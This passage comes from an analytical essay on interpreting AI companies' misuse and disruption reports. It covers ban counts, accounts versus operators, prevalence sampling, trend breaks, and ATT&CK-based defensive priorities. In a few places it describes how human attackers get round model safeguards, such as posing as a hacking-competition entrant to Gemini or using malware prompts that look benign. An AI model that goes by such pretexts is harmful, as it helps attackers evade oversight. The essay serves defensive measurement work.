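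The rate of 1 in 10,000 applies only to accounts. Investigators traced the 100 banned accounts to 36 operators, but nobody has worked out how many people are behind the other 999,900, so the share of people who are malicious is unknown. The share of conversations that are malicious is also unknown. If the company handled 50 million conversations that month, the share would be 1 in 500,000 with one malicious conversation per banned account and 1 in 500 with a thousand per account.

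An operator's chance of being detected also depends on how many accounts they have. Suppose each malicious account has a 10% chance of detection, independently of the others. The company would almost certainly catch at least one of the developer's 60 accounts, but only one in ten of the people who had a single account. A count of detected operators therefore overrepresents people with many accounts.

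OpenAI's case studies often leave out the number of ChatGPT accounts involved, so readers don't have even the numerator for a rate of misuse. Anthropic publishes more totals, but journalists have misread one of them as a measure of how common cyberattacks are.

### The 67% figure

In Anthropic's study of 832 accounts, 560 (67%) belonged to malware developers. Some press headlines got both the numerator and the denominator wrong, reporting that 67% of the accounts Anthropic banned had taken part in cyberattacks.

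Anthropic studied only accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity, so the share involved in cyber misuse is 100% by design. That figure can't be used to estimate the share among all banned accounts.

The numerator covers people who developed malware, some of whom may never have used it, so it is not a count of cyberattacks. It also leaves out 272 accounts that Anthropic banned for other malicious cyber activity.

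Anthropic's total number of bans shows how large the error is. The company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, which falls entirely within the study's period. If the headlines were right, about 970,000 of those accounts would have taken part in cyberattacks. The 832 accounts in the study make up less than 0.06% of the bans in the study's period. The share of bans for cyber misuse could be higher, because Anthropic didn't say how many other accounts it banned for that reason.

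Even among accounts banned for cyber misuse, the share that developed malware may be lower than 67%. A user who builds a program with Claude leaves code and a long conversation, while one who asks two questions about a target leaves very little. Malware developers may therefore have been more likely to meet the study's requirement for detail. The figures do show that in one year Anthropic found at least 560 accounts that it judged to be developing malware.

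### What Anthropic's ban totals include

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), a page of its Transparency Hub, lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026. Users can lose access for breaking the usage policy, the consumer or commercial terms of service, or the Supported Region Policy, which limits where people may use Claude. The page doesn't break down the total by reason, so a ransomware gang's account counts the same as that of a student who signed up from an unsupported country.

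Dividing the 11.4 million by the number of active accounts wouldn't give the prevalence of misuse, even under this broad definition. Some of the banned accounts may have been open for only a few minutes, in which case few of them would appear in a count of active accounts. The total also covers six months of bans, while a count of active accounts might cover a day or a month.

Some of the bans were mistakes. After 398,000 appeals in the same six months, Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, or about 0.4% of the total. As in earlier periods, there were few appeals compared with bans, so the true error rate could be much higher. A company can measure that rate directly by rechecking a random sample of its decisions. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a figure for how often enforcement is correct, called enforcement precision, which averaged about 91% on Facebook at the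 end of the first half of 2026. An AI company with the same precision would need to subtract about nine from every 100 bans before estimating prevalence.

Anthropic's child safety figures show how much a total can depend on the method of detection. In the first half of 2026, the company sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the American clearinghouse for child sexual abuse reports. Of these, 12,614 came from software that compares uploads with known abuse images, and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new ones. Without the classifier, Anthropic would probably have sent fewer reports, even if its users had behaved the same way.

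### Iran, China and Gemini

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) is unusual because it compares countries by both the number of groups and the amount of use. It covers state-backed hackers and influence operators who used the Gemini web application. A Google spokesperson told TechTarget that the research took place during 2024.

| Country | Hacking groups | Influence groups | Use of Gemini |
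|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | Over 10 | 8 | The most in both categories, including three quarters of influence prompts |
| China | Over 20 | 3 | Among the two highest for hacking groups |
| North Korea | 9 | None listed | No share given |
| Russia | 3 | 4 | Limited use by hacking groups |

China had more hacking groups on Gemini, but Iran's groups used it more. Which country's hackers misuse Gemini most therefore depends on whether you count groups or measure how much they use it.

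APT42, a group that specializes in phishing, accounted for over 30% of the Iranian hackers' use of Gemini. At least ten other groups shared the rest, so APT42 used Gemini at least four times as much as the average of the others. If it had switched to another company's chatbot, Iran's count would have dropped by only one group, but its use would have dropped by more than 30%. China might then have ranked first on both measures, but it's impossible to tell because Google Threat Intelligence Group didn't publish the totals.

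Influence operations were similarly concentrated. Iran accounted for 8 of the 15 groups in the table (53%) but 75% of the prompts. One group, DRAGONBRIDGE, was responsible for about three quarters of the Chinese activity.

None of these figures measures how common misuse is on Gemini. Google's analysts looked at actors they already knew about, so the totals leave out any group they had not identified. The totals also include some harmless requests, because the analysts counted all the use they could link to these actors. The Russian hackers made limited use of Gemini, and most of it appeared benign. Google suggested that they might be avoiding Western platforms to escape monitoring, or might prefer other models, so their low use of Gemini is weak evidence that they made little use of AI.

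Even the total number of groups is easy to get wrong. SC Media's *Google reveals Gemini AI use by more than 40 state-sponsored APTs* gives "more than 40" as the total for Iran, China, North Korea, Russia and at least 16 other countries. That figure is true but too low, because the four named countries alone account for more than 40 groups. Google found hacking groups from more than 20 countries, so the total would be about 60 even if each of the other countries had only one group.

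The comparison is hard to update from later editions. The November 2025 edition from Google Threat Intelligence Group has no group counts or country shares, and the February 2026 edition illustrates its findings with individual actors. These editions also cover more than Gemini, so a country's share of the cases in the May 2026 edition isn't its share of Gemini misuse. The country ranking is therefore evidence only about 2024.

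Counting groups may also have become less informative. In September 2026, John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, said that all threat actors can now be assumed to use AI in some way, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity*. If so, counting the groups that use AI is the same as counting all groups, and analysts would need to know how much each one uses AI, and for what, to compare them.

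### Sampling instead of counting bans

A company can avoid relying on its detection systems by taking a random sample. Suppose it draws 100,000 conversations from all those in a month and reviewers judge 20 of them to be malicious. The estimated prevalence is 20 per 100,000 conversations, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12 to 31. The sample includes conversations that the company's systems missed. If those systems had flagged five of the 20, the company could also make a rough estimate that they detect 25% of malicious conversations.

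AI companies have studied ordinary use of their models in a similar way, with software that sorts sampled conversations into categories so that staff don't have to read them. The same approach could estimate how common misuse is. The company would still have to choose whether to count conversations or accounts. A sample of conversations would give the share of conversations that involve misuse. To estimate the share of accounts, the company would need to sample accounts and review what each one did.

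Social media companies have published estimates of this kind for years. Facebook (2019) explained that it measures prevalence by sampling views of content and checking how many were of posts that broke its rules. A post's chance of being sampled rises in proportion to its views, which Facebook wants because harm depends on how many people see a post. The estimate includes rule-breaking posts that nobody reported and those that moderators wrongly left up. Meta reported that violent and graphic content made up 0.20% to 0.21% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026.

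YouTube's equivalent is the violative view rate, the share of views that go to videos that break its rules. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* introduced it to supplement the removal totals the company had published since 2018. Google then paid the statistician Arnold Barnett to assess the method. Barnett (2021) reported in *YouTube’s Violative View Rate Methodology* that the rate for the first quarter of 2021 was 0.18%, with a margin of error of 0.01 percentage points. YouTube also removed nearly 9.6 million individual videos that quarter. The removal total can't be used to calculate the violative view rate, because it doesn't include the videos YouTube missed or how often people watched them.

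Meta's figures for fake accounts show the difference between removals and prevalence more directly. Meta reported in *Report March 2026* (2026) that it acted against 692 million fake accounts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. It estimated that fake accounts made up about 4% of daily users in the third quarter and 5% in the fourth. Social Media Today puts Facebook's monthly users at more than 3 billion, and 4% to 5% of that would be roughly 120 to 150 million fake accounts, far fewer than Meta removes in a quarter. Both figures can be right because Meta closes many fake accounts within minutes of their creation. Those accounts add to removals but hardly affect the share of daily users.

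The number of removals also depends on when Meta stops an account. The total leaves out the millions of sign-ups that Meta blocks each day, according to the fake accounts page of its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*. If Meta blocked more of them, its removal total could fall even though just as many people were trying to create fake accounts. The total also includes accounts that most people wouldn't consider malicious, such as a personal profile for a pet.

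A "proactive rate" is the share of removed accounts or content that a company found before anyone reported it, so it doesn't measure how much of all misuse the company detected. Meta's *Scam Protection Center* states that the company removed 1.1 billion fake accounts and found 99.90% of them before anyone reported them. The rate would be the same if Meta had missed another billion accounts that nobody reported. Facebook (2021) made the same point about its proactive rate for hate speech, which was over 97%, and called prevalence its most important metric because it covers what the company missed.

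A rate estimated by sampling still depends on rules and reviewers. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement* notes that the violative view rate excludes spam and would rise if YouTube banned a new type of content. Stricter rules on gambling content slightly raised the rate in 2025, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. Meta once attributed an increase in prevalence largely to changes in reviewer training and procedures, Social Media Today reported. An AI company that published a prevalence figure would also need to publish its definition of misuse.

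### Is malicious use too rare to sample?

One objection to random sampling is that it wastes effort when misuse is rare. Suppose 200 of a company's one million accounts are malicious. A random sample of 10,000 accounts would contain about two of them, and about one such sample in seven would contain none. A sample of any practical size would probably miss the rarest and most dangerous misuse, such as work on biological weapons.

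Stratified sampling helps with moderately rare misuse. The company divides accounts into groups, or strata, by how risky they look, samples more heavily from the risky groups, and weights each group by its size in the final estimate. YouTube uses software to score videos for risk, divides them into five strata and has people review the samples. Barnett tested the approach on an invented population in which 0.2% of views broke the rules. The lowest-risk stratum held 80% of views but received about half of the 4,000 reviews. The typical error was 0.054 percentage points, compared with about 0.071 for a simple random sample of the same size. A simple random sample would need about 6,800 reviews to be as accurate.

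Suppose the AI company's software puts 10,000 of the million accounts in a high-risk group, and that this group contains 150 of the 200 malicious accounts. Reviewers check 5,000 accounts from the high-risk group and 5,000 from the other 990,000. They should find about 75 malicious accounts in the first sample, which gives an estimate of 150 for the high-risk group, give or take about 25. They will probably find none in the second sample. By a standard rule of thumb, finding no cases in a sample of *n* means the true rate is probably below 3/*n*, so the low-risk group could still contain up to about 600 malicious accounts.

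The company could then report that at least about 125 accounts were malicious, or 1 in 8,000, and that the total was probably below 800. This range is wide but more informative than a count of 100 bans, which sets no upper limit. Most of the uncertainty comes from accounts that looked harmless, so the company could narrow the range by reviewing more of those.

Reviewing large samples is expensive, and automated review can seriously overstate how common misuse is. If software wrongly labels 0.1% of harmless conversations as malicious, a sample of a million conversations will produce about 1,000 false cases. If only 200 conversations in the sample are really malicious, most of those flagged will be harmless. The company can have people check the flagged conversations, but this means reading private conversations, most of them harmless. Social media companies have an easier task because much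 of what they review is already public. Meta is starting to use AI to help measure prevalence, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), so evidence on how well this works may become available.

A harder problem is that some malicious conversations look harmless even to a careful reviewer. Google Threat Intelligence Group noted that the prompt built into the HONESTCUE malware would probably not seem malicious to someone who didn't know about the malware. In another case, a Chinese actor told Gemini it was taking part in a hacking competition. The group pointed out that the same questions would be benign from a real competitor. Larger samples don't solve this, because reviewers would mislabel such conversations each time.

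Reviewers would catch more of these cases if they looked at everything an account did and could compare it with what investigators know about existing groups. They would still miss some, so a company should present its estimate as the prevalence of misuse that reviewers can recognize. If reviewers make few false accusations, that figure is a lower bound on all misuse.

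## Can the reports show whether misuse is growing?

Growth is in one way easier to estimate than prevalence, because estimating it doesn't require knowing the detection rate, as long as that rate stays the same. If a company catches one malicious account in ten every month and its bans rise from 100 to 160, the true number of malicious accounts has also risen by 60%, from 1,000 to 1,600. But detection rates change, because companies improve their tools after each case and the people they ban change how they use accounts.

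### When bans create accounts

Growth in the number of banned accounts has two parts:

**growth factor in accounts = growth factor in operators × growth factor in accounts per operator**

A growth factor is the new figure divided by the old one, so a factor of 1.6 is a rise of 60%. "Accounts per operator" means all accounts divided by all operators, so it needs no separate adjustment for shared accounts.

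In the invented example, 36 operators had 100 accounts, or about 2.8 each. Suppose the malware developer needs one working account at all times, and the company takes 12 hours to find and ban each one. The developer uses 60 accounts in a 30-day month. The company then improves its detection and bans each account in six hours. The developer now needs 120 accounts to do the same amount of work, so the company's bans rise from 100 to 160. There are still 36 operators, but they have an average of 4.4 accounts each. The growth factor is 1.6 for accounts, 1 for operators and 1.6 for accounts per operator.

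Enforcement has produced the entire trend. It has also raised malware's share of the bans from 70% to 81%, although malware writers are still 11 of the 36 operators.

Stricter enforcement can also reduce the total number of bans. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI blocked new registrations as well as banning accounts when it acted against a scam center in Poipet, Cambodia, in August 2026. If the invented company blocked 54 of the developer's original 60 sign-ups, its bans would fall from 100 to 46, even though the same 36 people were still trying to misuse the service.

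The number of accounts can fall even when the number of operators grows. Suppose 30 new people arrive with one account each, while the developer learns to keep a single account active all month. Accounts fall by 29%, from 100 to 71, while operators rise by 83%, from 36 to 66.

Operators may also change their habits without any pressure from the company. The developer in OpenAI's *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (2025) used a new account for each small improvement to some malware. If the developer had worked twice as fast, the number of accounts would have doubled over the same period.

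Counting operators avoids these problems, but the count still depends on how many operators the company catches and how many customers it has. Anthropic's ban totals, which rose nearly eightfold between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, are especially hard to interpret. More customers, more repeat sign-ups, faster detection and stricter enforcement of regional limits could each have contributed to the rise, and the effect of each can't be determined from the totals alone.

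### From 33% to 56%

In Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts, Guru and colleagues state that the number of actors using AI for cyber operations "is growing" and that their actions carry higher risk. Their main evidence is the share of accounts that scored medium or higher on ARiES, Anthropic's 100-point risk score. That share rose from about 33.5% in the first six months of the study to 56.1% in the second six months.

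A share alone can't show whether the underlying number is growing, and the study's text doesn't give the number of accounts in either half. The table shows what the same two percentages would mean under three possible splits of the 832 accounts.

| Accounts in first half | Accounts in second half | Medium risk or higher, first half | Medium risk or higher, second half | Change in number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
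| 300 | 532 | 101 | 298 | Nearly tripled |
| 416 | 416 | 139 | 233 | Up by two-thirds |
| 560 | 272 | 188 | 153 | Down by a fifth |

Verizon's report covered the first 11 months of the data and counted 793 accounts, an average of 72 a month. Adding the twelfth month brought the total to 832, so that month seems to have contributed only 39. These figures are not evidence of growth, and they are only weak evidence of a decline because Anthropic may not have finished investigating the latest bans.

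Even the number of accounts in each half wouldn't show whether misuse is growing, because that number depends on how many accounts Anthropic's investigators could document in enough detail.

The change in the mix of accounts is much better supported. If the halves were about equal in size, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than seven points. But that calculation treats each account as a separate person. In a half of 416 accounts, the 22.6-point change is about 94 accounts. Four operators with 29 accounts each, like the person in Bangladesh who mass-produced fake news, could explain the whole change. That is unlikely, but Anthropic could check by repeating the calculation with one entry per operator.

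### Why the mix might have changed

Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may have contributed to the rise. If Anthropic got better at spotting people working inside a victim's network, more of them would appear in the second half even if users' behavior hadn't changed. For better detection to explain the whole rise, the chance of catching a riskier account, relative to a low-risk one, would have to increase about 2.5 times. That would be a big improvement in six months, but better detection could easily explain part of the rise.

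This problem will be worse in any follow-up study. Anthropic has used the results to update its detection tools, which now check specifically for signs of high-risk activity. The next sample should therefore contain more high-risk accounts whether or not there are more high-risk users.

Scores can also rise without any change in behavior, because the ARiES score depends partly on what investigators know about a user and may be higher when they know more. A small change in scores can also move many accounts across the line between low and medium risk. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, raising the average by about six points would be enough to increase the share above that line from 33.5% to 56.1%. Guru and colleagues give an average score only for the whole year (46.8), so it is unclear how far scores moved.

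New products may also have contributed to the rise. ARiES gives extra points for coding agents, and 80% of the accounts in the study misused Claude Code, which Anthropic had released shortly before the study period began. If more of the accounts used it in the second half, scores would have gone up. But the extra points probably explain little of the rise, since risk scores hardly differed between interfaces. Claude Code may have had a larger effect by letting people do more. An agent can search a victim's network instead of just explaining how, so a rise for that reason would be a real increase in risk.

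Coding agents could also have affected which accounts entered the study, because their sessions leave a detailed record of commands and results.

Some of the rise is probably real. Guru and colleagues saw more users with low or moderate skill taking part in live operations during the second half of the year, and Anthropic's later case studies include lone individuals running attacks that once needed a team. But the figures support a narrower claim than the study makes, which is that among banned accounts Anthropic could describe in detail, a larger share scored medium or higher in the second half. Anthropic's shorter summary of the study is more cautious. It describes the rise as "evidence consistent with" AI making attackers more threatening, and it doesn't include a growing number of actors among its three main conclusions.

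### Percent or percentage points?

Other figures in the study changed much less. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves, and the most common techniques stayed largely the same. The steady median is consistent with the rise in risk, because the number of techniques was only weakly related to the score. It also makes it less likely that the score rose simply because investigators recorded more about each account in the second half, since they would then probably have found more techniques per account.

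Guru and colleagues write that the growth was concentrated among users who did the most harmful things, such as lateral movement, stealing stored passwords and installing hidden access tools on web servers. But only 54 accounts used Claude for lateral movement all year. If each half of the year had the same number of accounts and all 54 fell in the second half, they would make up 13% of that half's accounts, well short of the 22.6-point rise. Guru and colleagues also found that later-stage attack tactics remained a small and stable share of observations throughout the year. Other activities must therefore account for much of the rise.

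The study reports changes in four techniques between the two halves. Account discovery rose by 8.9% and automated exfiltration (automatically sending stolen data out of a network) by 6.2%. "Develop Capabilities", the technique that includes malware development, fell by 12%, and phishing fell by 8.6%. Neither the study nor Anthropic's summary specifies whether these are percent changes or percentage-point changes.

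Reading a change as a percentage or as percentage points can give very different results. If 5% of accounts used a technique in the first half, an increase of 8.9% takes it to 5.4%, while an increase of 8.9 percentage points takes it to 13.9%. In a study of this size, chance could easily explain the first change but not the second. The two readings are closer for a common technique such as "Develop Capabilities", which 69% of accounts used. If both halves had the same number of accounts, a decrease of 12% would take it from about 73% to 65% of accounts, and a decrease of 12 points from 75% to 63%.

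Guru and colleagues refer to an increase in "occurrences" of account discovery, so a third possible reading is that they compared the raw number of observations. Raw numbers depend on how many accounts are in each half. If the second half had 20% more accounts, account discovery could have 8.9% more occurrences and still have become less common per account. On this reading, the 12% decrease would mean that the most common activity in the study was observed fewer times in the second half, which would be surprising if the number of malicious users was growing.

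### OpenAI's running total

OpenAI has published totals of the operations it has stopped. *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (May 2024) counted five in the previous three months. *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (October 2024) counted more than 20 since the start of the year, and the October 2025 report counted more than 40 since February 2024.

| Published | Total | What OpenAI counted | Period | Approximate number per month |
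|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 5 | Covert influence operations disrupted | 3 months | 1.7 |
| October 2024 | More than 20 | Operations and deceptive networks disrupted | 9 months | 2.2 |
| October 2025 | Over 40 | Networks disrupted and reported | 20 months | 2.0 |

A cumulative total cannot fall, so OpenAI's would have risen between October 2024 and October 2025 even if misuse had halved, as long as the company found at least one new network. The monthly rate is more informative, and it stayed at about two throughout. A team of roughly constant size would probably produce a steady rate if it wrote up as many cases as it had time for.

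The difference of about 20 between OpenAI's 2024 and 2025 totals isn't a reliable count of new networks, because OpenAI changed what it counted. The 2024 total covers everything disrupted, while the 2025 total covers only networks that OpenAI also reported. Any operations that OpenAI stopped in 2024 without describing them would be in the first total but not the second. The published figures, "more than 20" and "over 40", are also too vague for an exact subtraction.

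The press can easily treat such a total as evidence of growth. Scripps News' *‘Evolution, not revolution’* has a headline saying that OpenAI "tracks growing misuse of AI" and cites the 40 networks. OpenAI's own claims in its report were mostly about how people used AI, such as fitting it into work they already did.

OpenAI wrote that it was "increasingly" disrupting actors who used several companies' models. One example was the "A2Z" actor, which OpenAI recognized in an Anthropic case only because Anthropic had published the details. As more AI companies publish reports, investigators will find more users who appear on several platforms, even if such users are no more common than before.

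OpenAI doesn't seem to have kept the total up to date. The executive summary of its February 2026 report has no new figure, and neither do its reports of June and August 2026. The number of cases per report is a poor substitute, because OpenAI started to publish shorter reports more often. That number fell from ten in June 2025 to seven in October 2025 and February 2026, then to two in June 2026. But from June to early October 2026, OpenAI released at least five publications covering seven cases, including a model-distillation case that appears on its *Security* page.

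Operations that return after a ban also complicate the count. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2024) describes a Russian influence operation that the company banned that year. OpenAI's October 2025 report lists the same operation under "Recidivist Influence Activity". The company doesn't explain whether its total of 40 counts "Stop News" once or twice. A company that counts every return as a new network will report five networks if it bans the same group five times, much as faster bans raised the number of accounts in the invented example.

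### More serious cases

Cases can become more or less serious even when their number doesn't change. OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six according to how far an operation's content spreads beyond its own accounts. It put the two Chinese clusters in the June 2026 report in category one, and the Russian sham think tank in August at the lower end of category three. In October, it rated the Iranian operation "Bogus Bylines" a four and the Russian operation "Dark Clark" a five. Johnson reported in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) that these were the first high-impact influence campaigns OpenAI had disclosed, and that few earlier ones had been rated above a one or two.

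The ratings are based partly on evidence from outside OpenAI's platform. The Iranian operation placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen online outlets. The Russian operation spread a fake audio clip, and the Bolivian government had to deny a claim made in it.

An increase in the average rating would be weak evidence of a trend, because OpenAI may now be more selective about which cases it publishes. A new highest rating is stronger evidence, because OpenAI would have had every reason to report a category five operation if it had found one in 2024 or 2025. But the highest rating in a growing collection of cases tends to rise over time anyway, and two operations are too few to show that influence campaigns in general have become more effective.

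### Breaks in the series

Statisticians call a change in measurement that makes earlier and later figures hard to compare a break in series. Disruption reports have several kinds.

Merging groups can exaggerate recent growth. Suppose a company counts 30 groups in the first half of a year and 32 in the second, an increase of 7%. It then discovers that four of its labels from the first half belonged to the same group. The corrected first-half count is 27, so the increase becomes 19%. Analysts have had less time to find such links in recent activity, so the latest period usually contains more unmerged duplicates. A company that corrects its old totals will therefore tend to see growth in the most recent period, and some of that growth will disappear as analysts continue their work.

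Changes to MITRE ATT&CK have a similar effect on technique counts, though not within Guru and colleagues' study, which used version 18 for the whole year.

Companies also change the scope of their reports. OpenAI's 2024 total covered deceptive operations, and its October 2024 announcement emphasized state-linked hackers and covert influence. By February 2025, OpenAI also listed scams, spam and child exploitation among the abuses it wanted to prevent, and it says it first published a scam disruption in its report that month. If OpenAI was still publishing about two cases a month after adding scams, it may have been publishing fewer cases of the original kinds.

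The period a report covers can also be unclear. The introduction to Anthropic's September 2026 report describes operations "over the past eight months" but dates them from December 2025 to August 2026, which is up to nine months. The section on cyber operations refers to the past six months but covers the same dates. Dividing the same count by six months instead of nine would give a monthly rate 50% higher.

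New safeguards can cause a break too. Anthropic now blocks some prohibited requests to its most capable models in real time, including requests for ransomware. If people respond by giving up or switching to another company's model, investigators will have less activity to record. A later study might then find less malware development on Claude even if as many people as before were developing malware with AI.

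A company that changes its counting method can make its reports easier to compare by counting one period both ways. If the old method finds 100 cases in June and the new method finds 130, readers know that a rise from 100 in May to 130 in June could be due entirely to the new method.

### Evidence that would show a real trend

The most useful test would be to apply the same detection rule to old and new data. Suppose a company bans 100 accounts in January and 160 in June. It then runs its June detection tools on stored records from January and finds 150 accounts. Measured with the same tools, the number rose by about 7% rather than 60%, and most of the apparent growth came from better detection. The company could then group both sets of accounts by operator, using the same standard of evidence, to check whether more people were involved in June.

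Running the June tools on the January data may make growth look larger than it was, because the company designed those tools around recent tactics and they may miss methods that were common in January. Running the January tools on the June data makes growth look smaller, because by June malicious users have learned how to avoid them. If both tests show growth, the result is much harder to dismiss. The first test requires the company to have kept a sample of its January records, and privacy rules may limit what it can keep.

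The definitions also have to stay the same. To check the rise from 33% to 56%, Anthropic could rescore accounts from both halves with the same classifiers, hide the dates from reviewers, and publish the number of accounts and average score for each half. It would also need the number of active users, because if malicious users increased by 50% while all users doubled, misuse would have grown in absolute terms but become less common.

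Researchers can use data from outside the AI companies to test whether a trend extends beyond those companies' platforms. Security firms that respond to break-ins count cases whether or not an AI company has detected the attacker, and police forces collect complaints from victims. The FBI issued a public alert about fake law firms that target fraud victims, a scheme that OpenAI later found people running with ChatGPT. But a security firm's caseload also grows when it gains customers, and victims rarely know whether a scammer used AI. These sources are therefore better at showing whether an attack or fraud has become more common than whether AI is the reason. If criminals all adopted AI without committing more crimes, the AI companies' counts would rise but the police figures would not.

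Outside data is most useful when it is independent of the AI company's own investigations, but often it isn't. OpenAI began investigating "Stop News" after reading a threat report from Meta. If Meta assigned more staff to such work and published more leads, both companies' totals could rise even if the number of influence operations did not.

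## Which unit should set defensive priorities?

Defenders have to set priorities even when they don't know how common misuse is or whether it is growing. The right unit to count depends on the decision, because a ban closes an account, a court tries a person, and a detection rule targets a technique.

| Decision | Unit to count | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Banning users and improving sign-up checks | Account | Every malicious account got past the checks, whoever opened it |
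| Prosecution | Operator | A court needs evidence that a particular person used the accounts |
| Sanctions | Operator or organization | A government has to name whoever it sanctions |
| Warning likely victims | Operator or organization | Past targets suggest who may be next |
| Sharing evidence between companies | Operation | One operation can leave traces on several companies' services |
| Model safeguards | Technique | A filter has to judge a request, often before anyone knows who sent it |
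| Network detection | Technique | Defenders can usually see what an intruder does more easily than who the intruder is |

In the invented example, 36 operators had 100 accounts. A sign-up team that counted operators would overlook 64 of the 100 times its checks let a malicious account through. A prosecutor who counted accounts would expect 100 defendants instead of 36.

Investigators can give some warnings without knowing who the actor is. If they find a company's stolen data in a banned user's conversations, they can tell the company straight away. Other warnings depend on knowing whom an actor has targeted before. Anthropic found that GTG-20006, the Russian espionage actor, had copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and targeted a military drone maker, so other drone companies have reason to worry.

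Choosing which techniques to work on is harder, because MITRE ATT&CK lists hundreds of them. Defenders can rank techniques by how hard they are for an attacker to give up, how often they appear, or how much harm they lead to, and the three rankings can differ.

### The Pyramid of Pain

David Bianco set out the first approach in *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013), a blog post about a report Mandiant had just published on the hacking group APT1. Most of the public discussion was about Mandiant's conclusion that the group was a unit of the Chinese army. Bianco was more interested in the technical appendices, which he thought almost nobody was using well. Defenders discussed the long list of the group's domain names but paid little attention to the description of more than 40 of its tools.

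The pyramid ranks evidence by how much trouble it causes an attacker when defenders learn to recognize and block it. The table starts at the top, with the evidence that causes the most trouble.

| Level | What defenders recognize | What the attacker has to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | The behavior itself, whatever tool the attacker uses | Learn a new way of working |
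| Tools | Software the attacker brings along | Find or write a replacement and learn to use it |
| Network and host artifacts | Distinctive traces that a tool leaves | Work out what gave the tool away and change it |
| Domain names | The web addresses the attacker uses | Register new ones, which may take a day or two to work everywhere |
| IP addresses | The numerical addresses of the attacker's machines | Switch to others, with very little effort |
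| Hash values | A fingerprint calculated from a file's contents | Change any part of the file, however small |

Bianco thought attackers who lost several techniques at once might well give up. The ranking is a rule of thumb, and the post contains no measurements of how much difficulty each loss causes attackers.

*Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) describes a method for scoring detection rules based on this idea, developed by MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group that works with security companies. A rule scores well if evading it would take an attacker a lot of effort. The best rules detect something that nobody can avoid doing while using the technique.

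Such rules can cause many false alarms. Precision is the share of alerts that are really malicious. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Definitions*, it is high for file hashes but can be hard to achieve further up the pyramid. Suppose a company's administrators log in to other machines remotely 10,000 times a month, and an intruder does so five times. A rule that flags every remote login catches all five, but only about one alert in 2,000 is real. A rule that looks for the hash of the intruder's malware produces almost no false alarms, but fails as soon as the intruder changes the file.

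The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Summiting the Pyramid v3.0.0* tries to reduce this problem with a framework for judging intent when a technique also has innocent uses. One method is to look for techniques that occur together. A remote login soon after someone switches off antivirus software is more suspicious than either event alone.

### Ranking techniques by sightings

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Top ATT&CK Techniques* assumes that defending against every technique isn't practical, so it ranks them by three criteria to help defenders choose. Prevalence is how often attackers use a technique. A choke point is a step where many attack paths meet, so blocking it disrupts all of them. Actionability is how well defenders can detect or prevent the technique with publicly available methods. CrowdStrike notes that the criteria carry different weights, so the ranking still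 depends on a judgment about what matters most.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense measures how common techniques are by collecting "sightings", which are security events that contributors have matched to ATT&CK. Its *Key Results* covers more than 1.6 million sightings from August 2021 to September 2023. The top 15 techniques accounted for 82% of them, which suggests that defenders can cover a lot of activity with a short list. The most common technique was running commands and scripts, followed by obfuscation.

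But a sighting is a single event rather than a whole break-in, so one noisy infection may produce many. The security company Red Canary counts detections instead, and found at least one of its ten most common techniques in 46% of detections over five years. Adding the next ten techniques raised this by only 17 points, to 63%, so more than a third of detections involved none of the 20.

Rankings also depend on who collects the data. Scheduling a task to run later was the top technique in one set of sightings from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, but it wasn't in the top 15 of the next. The Center cautions that such shifts may reflect what its contributors can detect rather than what attackers do. Cyentia's *Multi-Source Analysis of Top MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* compared 22 public sources, which reported widely different trends. A third of the techniques in the catalog didn't appear in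 any of them.

A ranking for a particular threat can differ considerably from a general one. After studying 22 ransomware attacks, the Center and its partners ranked encrypting the victim's data first, although it was only 11th in the sightings. Their second-ranked technique, preventing the victim from restoring the system, wasn't in the top 15 sightings. Microsoft, which worked on the project, wrote that it still lacked a metric for the damage a technique does.

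AI companies and network defenders should also expect different rankings, because they see different parts of an attack. Stealing passwords from a computer's operating system ranked 9th in the sightings and using remote services ranked 10th, but fewer than 12 of the 832 banned accounts in Anthropic's study used Claude for remote services. Two-thirds of those 832 accounts used Claude to develop malware, which isn't in the top 15 sightings because a victim's security software can't observe an attacker writing code elsewhere. An AI company that set its priorities by the sightings would neglect malware development, the most common cyber misuse in Anthropic's data.

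### Frequency or risk?

Anthropic's figures support two different rankings. The risk scores below come from ARiES, the company's 100-point scale. Guru and colleagues published the average score for lateral movement but not for the two more common behaviors.

| Behavior | Accounts | Share of accounts | Average risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware development | 560 | 67.3% | Not published |
| Obfuscation | About 538 | 64.7% | Not published |
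| Lateral movement | 54 | 6.5% | 56.4 |
| All accounts in the study | 832 | 100% | 46.8 |

Malware development and obfuscation rank first by frequency, with lateral movement far behind, but lateral movement ranks first by association with high risk. That association is a correlation with a score Anthropic designed, and may partly reflect how the company awards points.

A company can combine frequency and harm by estimating what each defense would achieve:

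**harm prevented = accounts that show the behavior × average harm per account × share of that harm the defense prevents**

Malware development involves 560 accounts and lateral movement involves 54, a ratio of about 10.4. If defenses against each would prevent the same share of its harm, lateral movement should come first only if it causes more than about 10.4 times as much harm per account.

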